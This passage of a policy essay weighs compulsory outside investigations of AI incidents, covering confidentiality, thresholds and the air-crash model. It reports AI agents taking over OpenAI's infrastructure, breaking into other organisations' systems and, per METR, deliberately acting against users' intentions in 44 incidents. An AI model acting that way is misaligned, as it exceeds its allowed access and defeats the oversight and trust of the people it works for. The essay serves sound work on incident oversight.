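The main argument for making outside investigations compulsory is that the company under investigation now sets the terms. For example, the review by METR (2026) and Redwood Research left out the takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure, which OpenAI investigated itself, with oversight from its Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic has since given METR better terms. Their agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend it, and lets staff share confidential information, but Anthropic could have declined to sign it.

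Companies can also withdraw access they gave voluntarily. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* links to a report that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Under a separate agreement, specialists from Accenture will work inside Anthropic to monitor its development practices.

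Compulsion could also reveal failures that would otherwise stay private. The commentary *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that OpenAI's internal failures became known only because its agents hit an outside company. Anthropic searched its own transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure, which supports the worry that laboratories do not look hard until they have to. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that Anthropic had refused to provide information they requested, and they asked the company to commit to publishing METR's findings in full.

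Investigators need material that companies rarely publish, such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history. Most AI incident reports rely on public information, which leaves these out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) compares AI with aviation and healthcare, where formal reporting systems collect data on near misses as well as accidents.

Confidentiality is the most serious objection. Transcripts and network records can reveal a company's research and the weak points in its defences. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* cites both risks as its reasons for redacting the public version. Investigators can also be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

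Investigating every incident in depth would also be impractical. METR has already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and few organisations have the skills to do one. Companies might keep fewer records, or look less hard for incidents, if each discovery triggered an inquiry.

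The air-crash model answers some of these objections. The National Transportation Safety Board enlists manufacturers for their technical knowledge. Courts may not use its conclusions as evidence in damages suits, so companies have less reason to hide mistakes. The model does not solve the problem of sensitive records, so an AI investigator would need strong security and the right to keep some evidence private. The investigator would also need rules on who may edit its public report, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report.

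Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support deeper access for independent evaluators, including who pays them and how to protect their independence. The proposal will cover evaluators in general, and may or may not recommend compulsory investigations.

A law would also need a clear threshold. Unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would be a practical one, since it is easier to establish than a model's intent. This threshold would have covered the break-ins involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not the takeover of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July if that had happened alone, because the damage stayed inside the company. A second threshold, met when any agent gains administrator rights over a laboratory's shared infrastructure, would cover such takeovers.
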